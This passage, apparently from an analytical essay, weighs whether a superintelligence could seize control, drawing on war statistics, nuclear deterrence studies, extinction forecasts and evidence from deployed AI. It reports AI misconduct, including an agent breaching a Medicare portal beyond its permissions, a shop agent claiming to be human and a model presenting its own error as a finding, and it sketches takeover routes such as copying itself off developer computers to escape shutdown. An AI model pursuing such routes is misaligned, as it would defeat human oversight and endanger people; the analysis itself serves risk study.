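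Arreguín-Toft explains these outcomes by the strategies each side used. A direct strategy attacks or resists the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one tries to break the enemy's will through guerrilla warfare or attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when their strategies differed. Wars of the second kind also lasted almost twice as long. In Vietnam, the United States was about 50 times as powerful as its opponent by his measure, and it won most of the large battles but couldn't defeat the guerrillas.

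But strategy explains only a small part of the trend. Wars with mismatched strategies rose from 5.9% of the total in the first period to 22.2% in the last. At the win rates above, that increase would have reduced the stronger side's share of victories by about six percentage points, but the share fell by 39. Other possible causes include the spread of modern weapons and the rise of nationalism, which made people more willing to die resisting foreign rule.

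Andrew Mack's older explanation for why weaker sides sometimes win is that they have more will to fight. They are fighting for survival and the stronger side usually isn't, so its public or elite tires of the war first. Arreguín-Toft objects that powerful states sometimes convince themselves that a distant war is vital, and that Mack's theory doesn't explain why weaker sides now win more often than they used to.

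People resisting a superintelligence might do worse than these figures suggest if it were the stronger side. It would have no war-weary public, and it might not show the restraint that guerrillas partly depend on. In the nineteenth-century Caucasus, Russian troops cut down the forests that hid Chechen fighters, and resistance soon collapsed. People would have more leverage if the system still needed their labour.

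The 28.5% of wars that weak sides won would be a poor guide to the chances of a superintelligence that started as the weaker side. Most of the weak sides were defending themselves, and outlasting an invader is much easier than conquering one. North Vietnam made the United States leave but could never have occupied it. Arreguín-Toft cites the political scientist T. V. Paul's count of just 20 wars that weaker powers started between 394 BC and 1993, only 11 of which are in Arreguín-Toft's data.

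### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies choosing Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso only because they were convenient cases. He argues that Cortés and Pizarro conquered the two largest empires in the Americas, and that all three men came from the same small region within a few decades. He also predicted a third example before he found Afonso. But finding another success doesn't show how many attempts failed.

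Two men who appear in the famous stories led expeditions that failed in the same period. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom only four reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men. He died during the expedition, which conquered nothing, and about half of his men reached Mexico after four years.

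De Soto had the technology and experience that Kokotajlo credits for the conquistadors' success, but the region had no emperor whose capture would have given him control of a large state. Centralised societies may therefore be easier for a small group to take over, because the group can use the existing chain of command. The modern world as a whole has no central authority, but individual governments and companies do.

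A fair sample would include every attempt by a small force to conquer a much larger society, whether or not it succeeded. It should also include coups, since an AI system might start inside the institutions it was trying to control. The known failures and the data on unequal wars suggest that small attacking forces usually fail, but this is a rough judgement without a full count.

It would take far more cases to show that such attempts succeed reliably. Even if the true success rate were only 50%, three attempts in a row would all succeed one time in eight. Being 95% confident that the rate was above 95% would require 59 independent successes with no failures.

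The people on both sides of these conflicts were also about equally intelligent. The conquerors had advantages in weapons, experience, organisation and immunity to disease, which were sometimes enough, especially against divided opponents. No war between human groups involved a gap in intelligence like the one between people and a superintelligence, or between humans and chimpanzees. A gap that large might make success much more reliable, but more examples of human conquest couldn't show whether it would.

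## Scenario studies of war and extinction, and expert forecasts

No past war shows how a superintelligence would fare against states with nuclear weapons, so analysts have to rely on reasoning. Some break a possible attack into parts and ask whether each could work. Others collect probabilities from experts. Both methods are better than a loose guess because people have to state and defend their assumptions, but the results are limited by what the analysts can imagine. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, for example, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, twelve years before an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

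In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) write that the most common mistake about AI is to underestimate it, and the second most common is to assume "arbitrarily powerful, even godlike" systems that can do anything.

### Fifteen warheads out of three hundred

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. To avoid retaliation, an attacker must disable nearly every submarine, mobile launcher and missile silo at about the same time. If a country had 300 warheads, even a surprise attack that destroyed 95% of them would leave 15, enough to devastate 15 cities.

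Destroying every launcher gets harder as the number of launchers grows. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To be 99% sure of getting all 100, it needs about a 99.99% chance against each one. The attacker's odds would be better if a new kind of sensor exposed every launcher at once, but a single flaw in that sensor could then make the attack miss them all.

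Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, think AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast on AI risk, they considered three ways to escape retaliation: destroying all the enemy's weapons, cutting the communications that control them, and shooting down any that are launched.

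Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam those sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so if even one escaped, the attack could fail.

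AI looks better suited to finding mobile launchers, because the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can study. But many countermeasures are cheap, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster. A country can therefore protect its launchers even if its AI is worse than the attacker's.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to fire back if an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to order retaliation if its leaders were dead.

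Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president might not believe it, or might not be sure enough to act. A superintelligence acting for itself wouldn't have to convince a president, but it would have the same difficulty checking its plan.

Experts and policymakers disagree about how much certainty an attacker needs. Most academic theorists think victory is meaningless if even a few enemy weapons survive. But the United States has long followed a policy of damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A state that took this view might attack with far less than perfect information, particularly if it expected its enemy to strike first.

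Wealth gives a country surprisingly little power to coerce a rival as long as some of the rival's weapons survive. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but can rarely make it do anything it strongly objects to. A superintelligence that outgrew every nuclear power economically might have similar trouble.

### The limits of genius and speed in battle

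Factors other than nuclear weapons also limit what skilled generals can achieve. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) considers what a military AI could gain by making better decisions and by making them faster.

Armies try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. In 1940 Germany defeated France by sending its main force through the Ardennes while Allied troops were moving into the Low Countries. If the Allied commanders had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. Weisiger concludes that an AI might identify the best gamble available but could still lose.

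Weisiger expects the largest advantage in cyberwar, but points out that an AI has no reliable way into a computer that isn't connected to any network. The Stuxnet worm did get into an isolated Iranian plant, probably on a USB drive that someone carried in, and damaged centrifuges there. That attack needed somebody's help or carelessness, which a persuasive AI might get but couldn't count on.

On land, defending troops spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. Weisiger writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". An AI could find the plan of attack with the fewest losses, but those losses might still be heavy. Faster decisions would help more, for instance in directing swarms of drones. In Ukraine, however, both sides have countered drones with jamming and ordinary netting, and any weapon that works well becomes the enemy's main target.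 An army led by AI would lose equipment quickly, so it could advance only as fast as its factories replaced the losses.

Winning battles might not end resistance either, as the United States found in Iraq and Afghanistan. Weisiger adds that people might resist more stubbornly if they suspected that an AI was producing the conqueror's propaganda, even when the message was true.

These are good reasons to doubt that the first country with a capable military AI would win easily. They are weaker against a superintelligence with its own industry, because it could replace machines faster than its opponents could and might not want to govern anyone. Weisiger also assumes that nuclear weapons will remain easier to hide than to find, and easier to launch than to stop.

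### Whether military research could outrun the defences

Pimpale (2026) doubts both assumptions. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. The attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. More accurate weapons might weaken that reluctance by allowing smaller warheads, which could cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands.

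The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence is a losing strategy. Pimpale expects AI to do most of the design, management and paperwork that make military hardware expensive. If interceptors then cost $100,000, while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have a tenfold cost advantage.

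But this example only works if costs fall a hundredfold. The same article predicts roughly a tenfold fall by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall is ambitious. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, research, development and overheads account for about half to 70% of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper, because much of the price of specialised components covers design and testing.

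In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because mobile launchers and bombers are at their bases and only a handful of submarines are at sea. If three were at sea, a 95% chance of finding each would give an 86% chance of finding them all, far higher than the chance of finding 100 scattered launchers.

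Missile defence would have to stop any warheads that survived. According to Pimpale, the present American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it used all of them against the 15 surviving warheads in the earlier example, and the enemy used no decoys, one or two warheads would still get through on average. Pimpale therefore imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each but only $10 billion at $100,000 each.

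So many interceptors are needed because most of them are in the wrong part of their orbit at any given moment. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take more than 1,600 to reliably stop one North Korean missile. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles were faster. That might be enough against the remains of an arsenal but not against an intact one, so the defence would work only if the first strike had already been very successful.

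Time may matter more than money. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare an attack, but puts America's current lead over China at only seven months. Unless that lead grew, China could copy much of the technology or respond to it before the attack was ready. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see a state building a missile shield or filling an ocean with sensors. They might not notice if AI got much better at analysing data the state already collected, which could give that state a brief chance to attack.

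*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues more broadly that deterrence has survived partly because each new weapon arrived slowly enough for rivals to respond. If the United States had acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. AI that automated military research might produce an advance at least that large.

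Even so, the essay argues that it is unlikely that any state could be sure enough of success to risk a first strike. It predicts that deterrence would give countries time, which helps only those that can use it. China has its own AI industry and could keep strengthening its forces. Russia has almost none, so it would gradually fall behind until it could no longer resist. But Russia kept its nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed, and North Korea has stayed independent despite being extremely poor. Falling behind economically therefore isn't enough to leave a country unable to resist. The leader's technology would also have to make that country's old weapons useless.

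Goldstein and Salib suggest that a state that feared losing its deterrent might let more people order a launch, or build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. Such measures would make a disarming strike harder but accidental war more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that states will take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they trust their second-strike capability. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a malfunction. A state that removed people like Petrov to act faster would also remove some of the people a hostile AI system would have to deceive.

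### What deterrence leaves unprotected

Goldstein and Salib argue that the winner of a race to build advanced AI wouldn't "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence held, but it could win wars in which its nuclear rivals had less at stake. For example, American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over it.

A patient superintelligence might therefore make many small demands, each too small for its opponents to fight a nuclear war over. But nobody knows exactly which demand would provoke one anyway. If each of 20 demands carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would be about 33%. Better predictions of how leaders would react could lower that risk, but the predictions would have to be right about particular people under extreme pressure.

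Deterrence also assumes that the attacker cares about what retaliation would destroy. A state cares about its cities, but an AI system might not. One reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an AI could accept losing 99% of its own side if it completely destroyed the enemy, because the surviving copies could rebuild. At Binder's growth rate, an automated economy could rebuild in less than seven years, a delay that would hardly matter to a system with plans for the next million years. The essay's author agrees that such an agent would be willing to strike with a much smaller lead.

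This works only for a system that no longer needs people. While a system still needs them, a nuclear war would destroy the power stations, mines and chip factories that keep it running. Even a fully automated economy might not recover if the surviving 1% couldn't make some essential part. A system might also value something a war would ruin, such as the biosphere.

Retaliation also requires a target, and if a superintelligence were running in data centres in several countries, those countries might have to bomb their own territory to punish it. Threatening a host country's government would help only if that government could still switch the system off. The system might not need to attack the arsenals if it could influence the people who command them.

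### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change, and asked only whether it could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

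The team counted only the death of every human as extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a population of a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and widely spread. It couldn't rule out extinction through pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate, but it found that any attempt to cause extinction in these ways would be "immensely challenging" and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

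To cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human support long enough to kill those who survived the collapse of society. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

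The team found possible routes to extinction but no conclusive one. This could be because extinction is very hard to cause, or because three people failed to think of the easiest method. A superintelligence wouldn't be limited to dangers that people already worry about. The finding that an AI would need to operate without human support is more robust than the conclusions about particular weapons, because it would apply to almost any method.

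Critics of the study reply that humans would lose control to an AI system before going extinct, and that the system could take control without a weapon capable of killing everyone. Once it ruled the world, it could cause extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked, so the difficulty of killing everyone at once would hardly protect people. Conquerors usually need to kill only a small part of a population. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered the next day.

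The reply is right that extinction is a much harder goal than control, but Rotterdam doesn't show that control is easy. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands and could credibly threaten to bomb other cities, and the Dutch had no way to retaliate. An AI system would need comparable force, or some other way to make resistance seem hopeless, and some of its opponents would have nuclear weapons. RAND's result is therefore better evidence about a system whose goal is to kill everyone soon than about one whose goal is control.

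### Forecasters who couldn't agree

Forecasts cover a wider range of possibilities than scenario studies, because forecasters can allow for methods they can't describe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

To find out why such people disagree, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Participants in both groups read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic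 spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
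| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The researchers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't represent expert opinion in general. The gap's persistence is more informative. It barely closed, and misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because the participants could summarise each other's arguments well. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the public and political response to AI as the reason, rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

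The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The forecasters estimated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

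Most of the disagreement concerned the longer term. The groups differed over how soon AI would far exceed people at everything that matters, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, such as large mammals on most continents.

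The dates in the table bear most directly on whether superior capability brings control. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, but the median sceptic expected humans to remain the main force in the world for about another 350 years. Some sceptics argued that physical abilities would matter too, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the reasons for this long delay as a topic for further research. The question about dates also covered peaceful handovers, so an early date isn't necessarily a prediction of a takeover.

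### What the percentages leave out

A forecast of catastrophe can't be read as a forecast that a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to take over. It combines the chance that people build one, the chance that it tries to do something catastrophic, and the chance that it succeeds. With an 88% chance of sufficiently powerful AI, two people could both arrive at a total of about 20% as follows:

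- One thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious attempt and a 45% chance that it works (0.88 × 0.5 × 0.45).
- The other thinks there is a 25% chance of a serious attempt and a 90% chance that it works (0.88 × 0.25 × 0.9).

The second person thinks a superintelligence would reliably get its way, and the first doesn't. The sceptics' 0.12% is just as ambiguous. It could mean that attempts would nearly always fail, or that they would almost never happen.

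Good forecasting records help only a little with such distant questions. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The record on AI progress is also mixed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, about ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. But someone could misjudge how quickly AI would become capable and still be right about how much control capability brings.

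Respondents to larger surveys spend less time on their answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, half gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Across four wordings of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, according to DailyAI.

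The *Scientific American* article objects to how the survey framed these questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* agrees that seemingly unimportant details of wording can change the answers, so AI Impacts keeps using several versions and reports the differences. A more basic problem is that the respondents are experts in building AI, not in war, politics or industry. They may know how capable an AI system could become without knowing how hard it would be to take over a country.

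People who work on catastrophic risks give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in that field gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and a mean of 34%. The question wasn't limited to AI, and people who think the danger is small are less likely to work in the field, so the higher figures don't show that opinion has shifted since the 2023 survey.

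Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei's figure of 25% is for things going "really, really badly", which could mean much less than extinction, so these percentages aren't directly comparable.

Judgements about present systems are more reliable, because people can test those systems. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

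## What deployed AI systems show

AI systems already write software, help scientists, run small businesses and use other people's computers. None is superintelligent, but their record is the only direct evidence of how much a gain in AI capability changes things outside the computer.

### Seventeen times the code, a third more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They looked at three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete a whole task alone. Because many developers use AI privately, they compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

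The table shows the combined effect of all three generations. A commit is a set of related changes that a developer saves together, and a pull request is a developer's request for colleagues to check changes before they become part of the project.

| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
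| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Finished releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links. A release needs code, but it also needs people to check the code, combine it and decide that it is ready, and extra code is a poor substitute for their effort. In a simplified version of their model, with one stage and both inputs counting equally,

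output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from their estimate of how easily one input can replace the other. If both inputs start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%.

Better tools led to more releases, but the gain in releases became smaller relative to the gain in commits. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by about 40% and releases by 10%, a quarter as much. With all three generations of tools, releases rose only a sixth as much as commits. The model predicts this pattern as long as people still do the later stages.

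Another bottleneck appears after software is released. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Better programming would help only with the first problem.

The study covers public projects and consumer apps but not the software that companies write for their own use. An AI company doesn't need to find customers for the code it writes for its own experiments, so the figures may be weak evidence of how much AI can speed up AI research.

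### Untested ideas pile up

Scientists report a similar pattern. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They spent most of that time on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending a lot of time checking AI output. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates. The researchers who ran the survey mostly work for Google, which sells AI tools but has no obvious reason to exaggerate the backlog.

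Suppose a laboratory's researchers think of four ideas a week and can test five. If AI triples the number of ideas to 12, the laboratory tests five a week instead of four, a gain of 25%, and its backlog grows by seven ideas a week. Making the AI better at producing ideas would then only add to the backlog, whereas doubling the laboratory's equipment would double the number of ideas it tests.

However, when there are more hypotheses than a laboratory can test, researchers can choose among them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when reasoning is abundant, the difficulty becomes deciding what to try. For example, AI agents in Google's Co-Scientist debated and ranked biomedical hypotheses, but experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory. As in Luuk's model, better choices yield more discoveries from the same number of tests. *AI Scientists as Engines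 of Discovery* (2026) points out that AI can also improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could match.

So far, scientists mostly use general AI models for desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, and the scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests.

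AI can also speed up physical work by advising the people who do it. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics had to get a robot dog to perform various tasks. A team with access to Anthropic's model Claude got more done, and faster, than a team with only the internet. However, a robot dog responds at once, while a laboratory growing cells has to wait for them to grow, however good the advice is.

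### Running a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested whether an AI system could pursue a goal for months among real people. Claude, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic concluded after the first phase that it would not hire Claudius, which had lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

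The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, went much better. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Newer models helped, and so did ordinary business tools, such as a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it promised anything. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but made both more realistic.

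Adding an AI manager, called Seymour Cash, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

Customers could still fool the system. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee told them about the law. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard for less than the minimum wage. It also accepted, without evidence, one employee's account of how colleagues had voted on a name for the manager, then announced that another employee was the new chief executive. The people running the experiment had to take back control.

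These failures matter for the claim about steering because many of the customers were deliberately working against the shopkeeper, as people would against a hostile AI system. But Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful, which made the models act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". A superintelligence pursuing its own goals might not have that weakness. The models are also about a year old.

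### Two thirds of a job

Epoch AI gave six newer models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

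The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as analysing data, than at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to work, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. This mistake is especially relevant to steering because an agent that relies on feedback has to distinguish facts about the world from the results of its own errors, or it will correct the wrong thing.

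In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models still didn't meet the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Systems with similar test results can therefore differ a lot in what they get done.

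A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI can replace 82% of an employee, because the work may take nearly as long as before if a person has to find and repair the mistakes. But once the output is reliably good enough, the person can stop checking it. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

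### Right almost every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently AI models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 questions, each in four slightly different versions, and each model answered every version six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets 16 answers in a row right, four for each version of a question.

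The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% on the stricter score. The table compares some of the results with the scores we would expect if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
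| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 8% |

The models did better than they would have if their errors were independent, because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. On average, about half of a model's shortfall from a perfect score came from versions it got wrong every time, and the rest from versions it sometimes got right. A majority vote can't correct an answer that is wrong every time, just as it can't correct a flaw that stored copies share. Switching to a different model may not help either. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same version, though they rarely failed the other three.

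More reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less with visual questions than with mathematical ones. When Kelly and colleagues reduced its reasoning, its strict score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions but by only three on visual ones. Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. Such errors would handicap a system trying to run factories or robots, because it would have to see what was happening.

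The scores understate how reliable the models are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. People working alone with pen and paper answered only 91% of the original versions correctly, even after the researchers had removed the questions people found hardest. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right about a fifth of the time. People can still run airlines and power stations because they check one another's work and design procedures that tolerate mistakes. An AI system could do the same where it had time to check and its mistakes were reversible.

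### Beyond permission

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The government learned of the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to Kobie (2026). He called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays inside the Australian government as well.

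Access to a statistics website is very far from control of a country, and an agent can exceed its permissions without wanting power. But the government that owned the website couldn't respond for about three months, whereas the earlier calculation about trying ten routes in turn assumed that people stop a system as soon as they notice a failed attempt. A hostile system could do a great deal in three months, especially if it thought much faster than people.

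A government can also act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

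The order shows that a state can remove a leading AI system from use within days, at least when a company it can punish runs the system on known computers. It doesn't show that a state could stop a system that resisted, because Anthropic obeyed, and withdrawing a model from customers doesn't erase it. The order would have had much less effect on a model that anyone can download, because the government would have needed to find every copy. A superintelligence would have good reason to get copies of itself onto computers outside its developer's control before anyone tried to stop it.

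### Would a superintelligence face the same delays?

On one reading, all these delays are lasting features of the world, because experiments take time, customers have limited attention, opponents lie, and governments intervene. On another, most of the delays come from weak models and slow people, so a superintelligence acting for itself would avoid them.

The second reading fits software best. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six to write the code and four to check it. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, which is only about twice as fast. If AI also does the checking ten times faster, the project takes one week. Automating the last stage therefore increases speed far more than automating the first. AI's effect could grow suddenly once people no longer had to check its work, so today's modest rise in releases is a poor guide to what would happen after that.

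AI systems are also improving quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The chance of getting 16 easy answers right rose from about 50% to 74% between two versions of Claude Fable.

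Models still have a lot of room to improve on harder tests. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering fields such as chip design, biology and finance, on which the best model scores 12%. But this score reflects the weakness of current models, which a superintelligence would not have.

The first reading is more convincing for laboratory work, because greater intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster, and for anything that depends on other people's decisions. A superintelligence couldn't give people more hours in the day to use new apps, although one seeking control might not care whether anyone used them. How quickly companies and governments would adopt its technology is a separate dispute.

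The people in the process slow AI systems down, but removing them would also remove their help. Claudius could not have sold anything without the employees who delivered its stock and filled its shelves. Programmers checked the AI-written code before release, and scientists ran the experiments that AI suggested.
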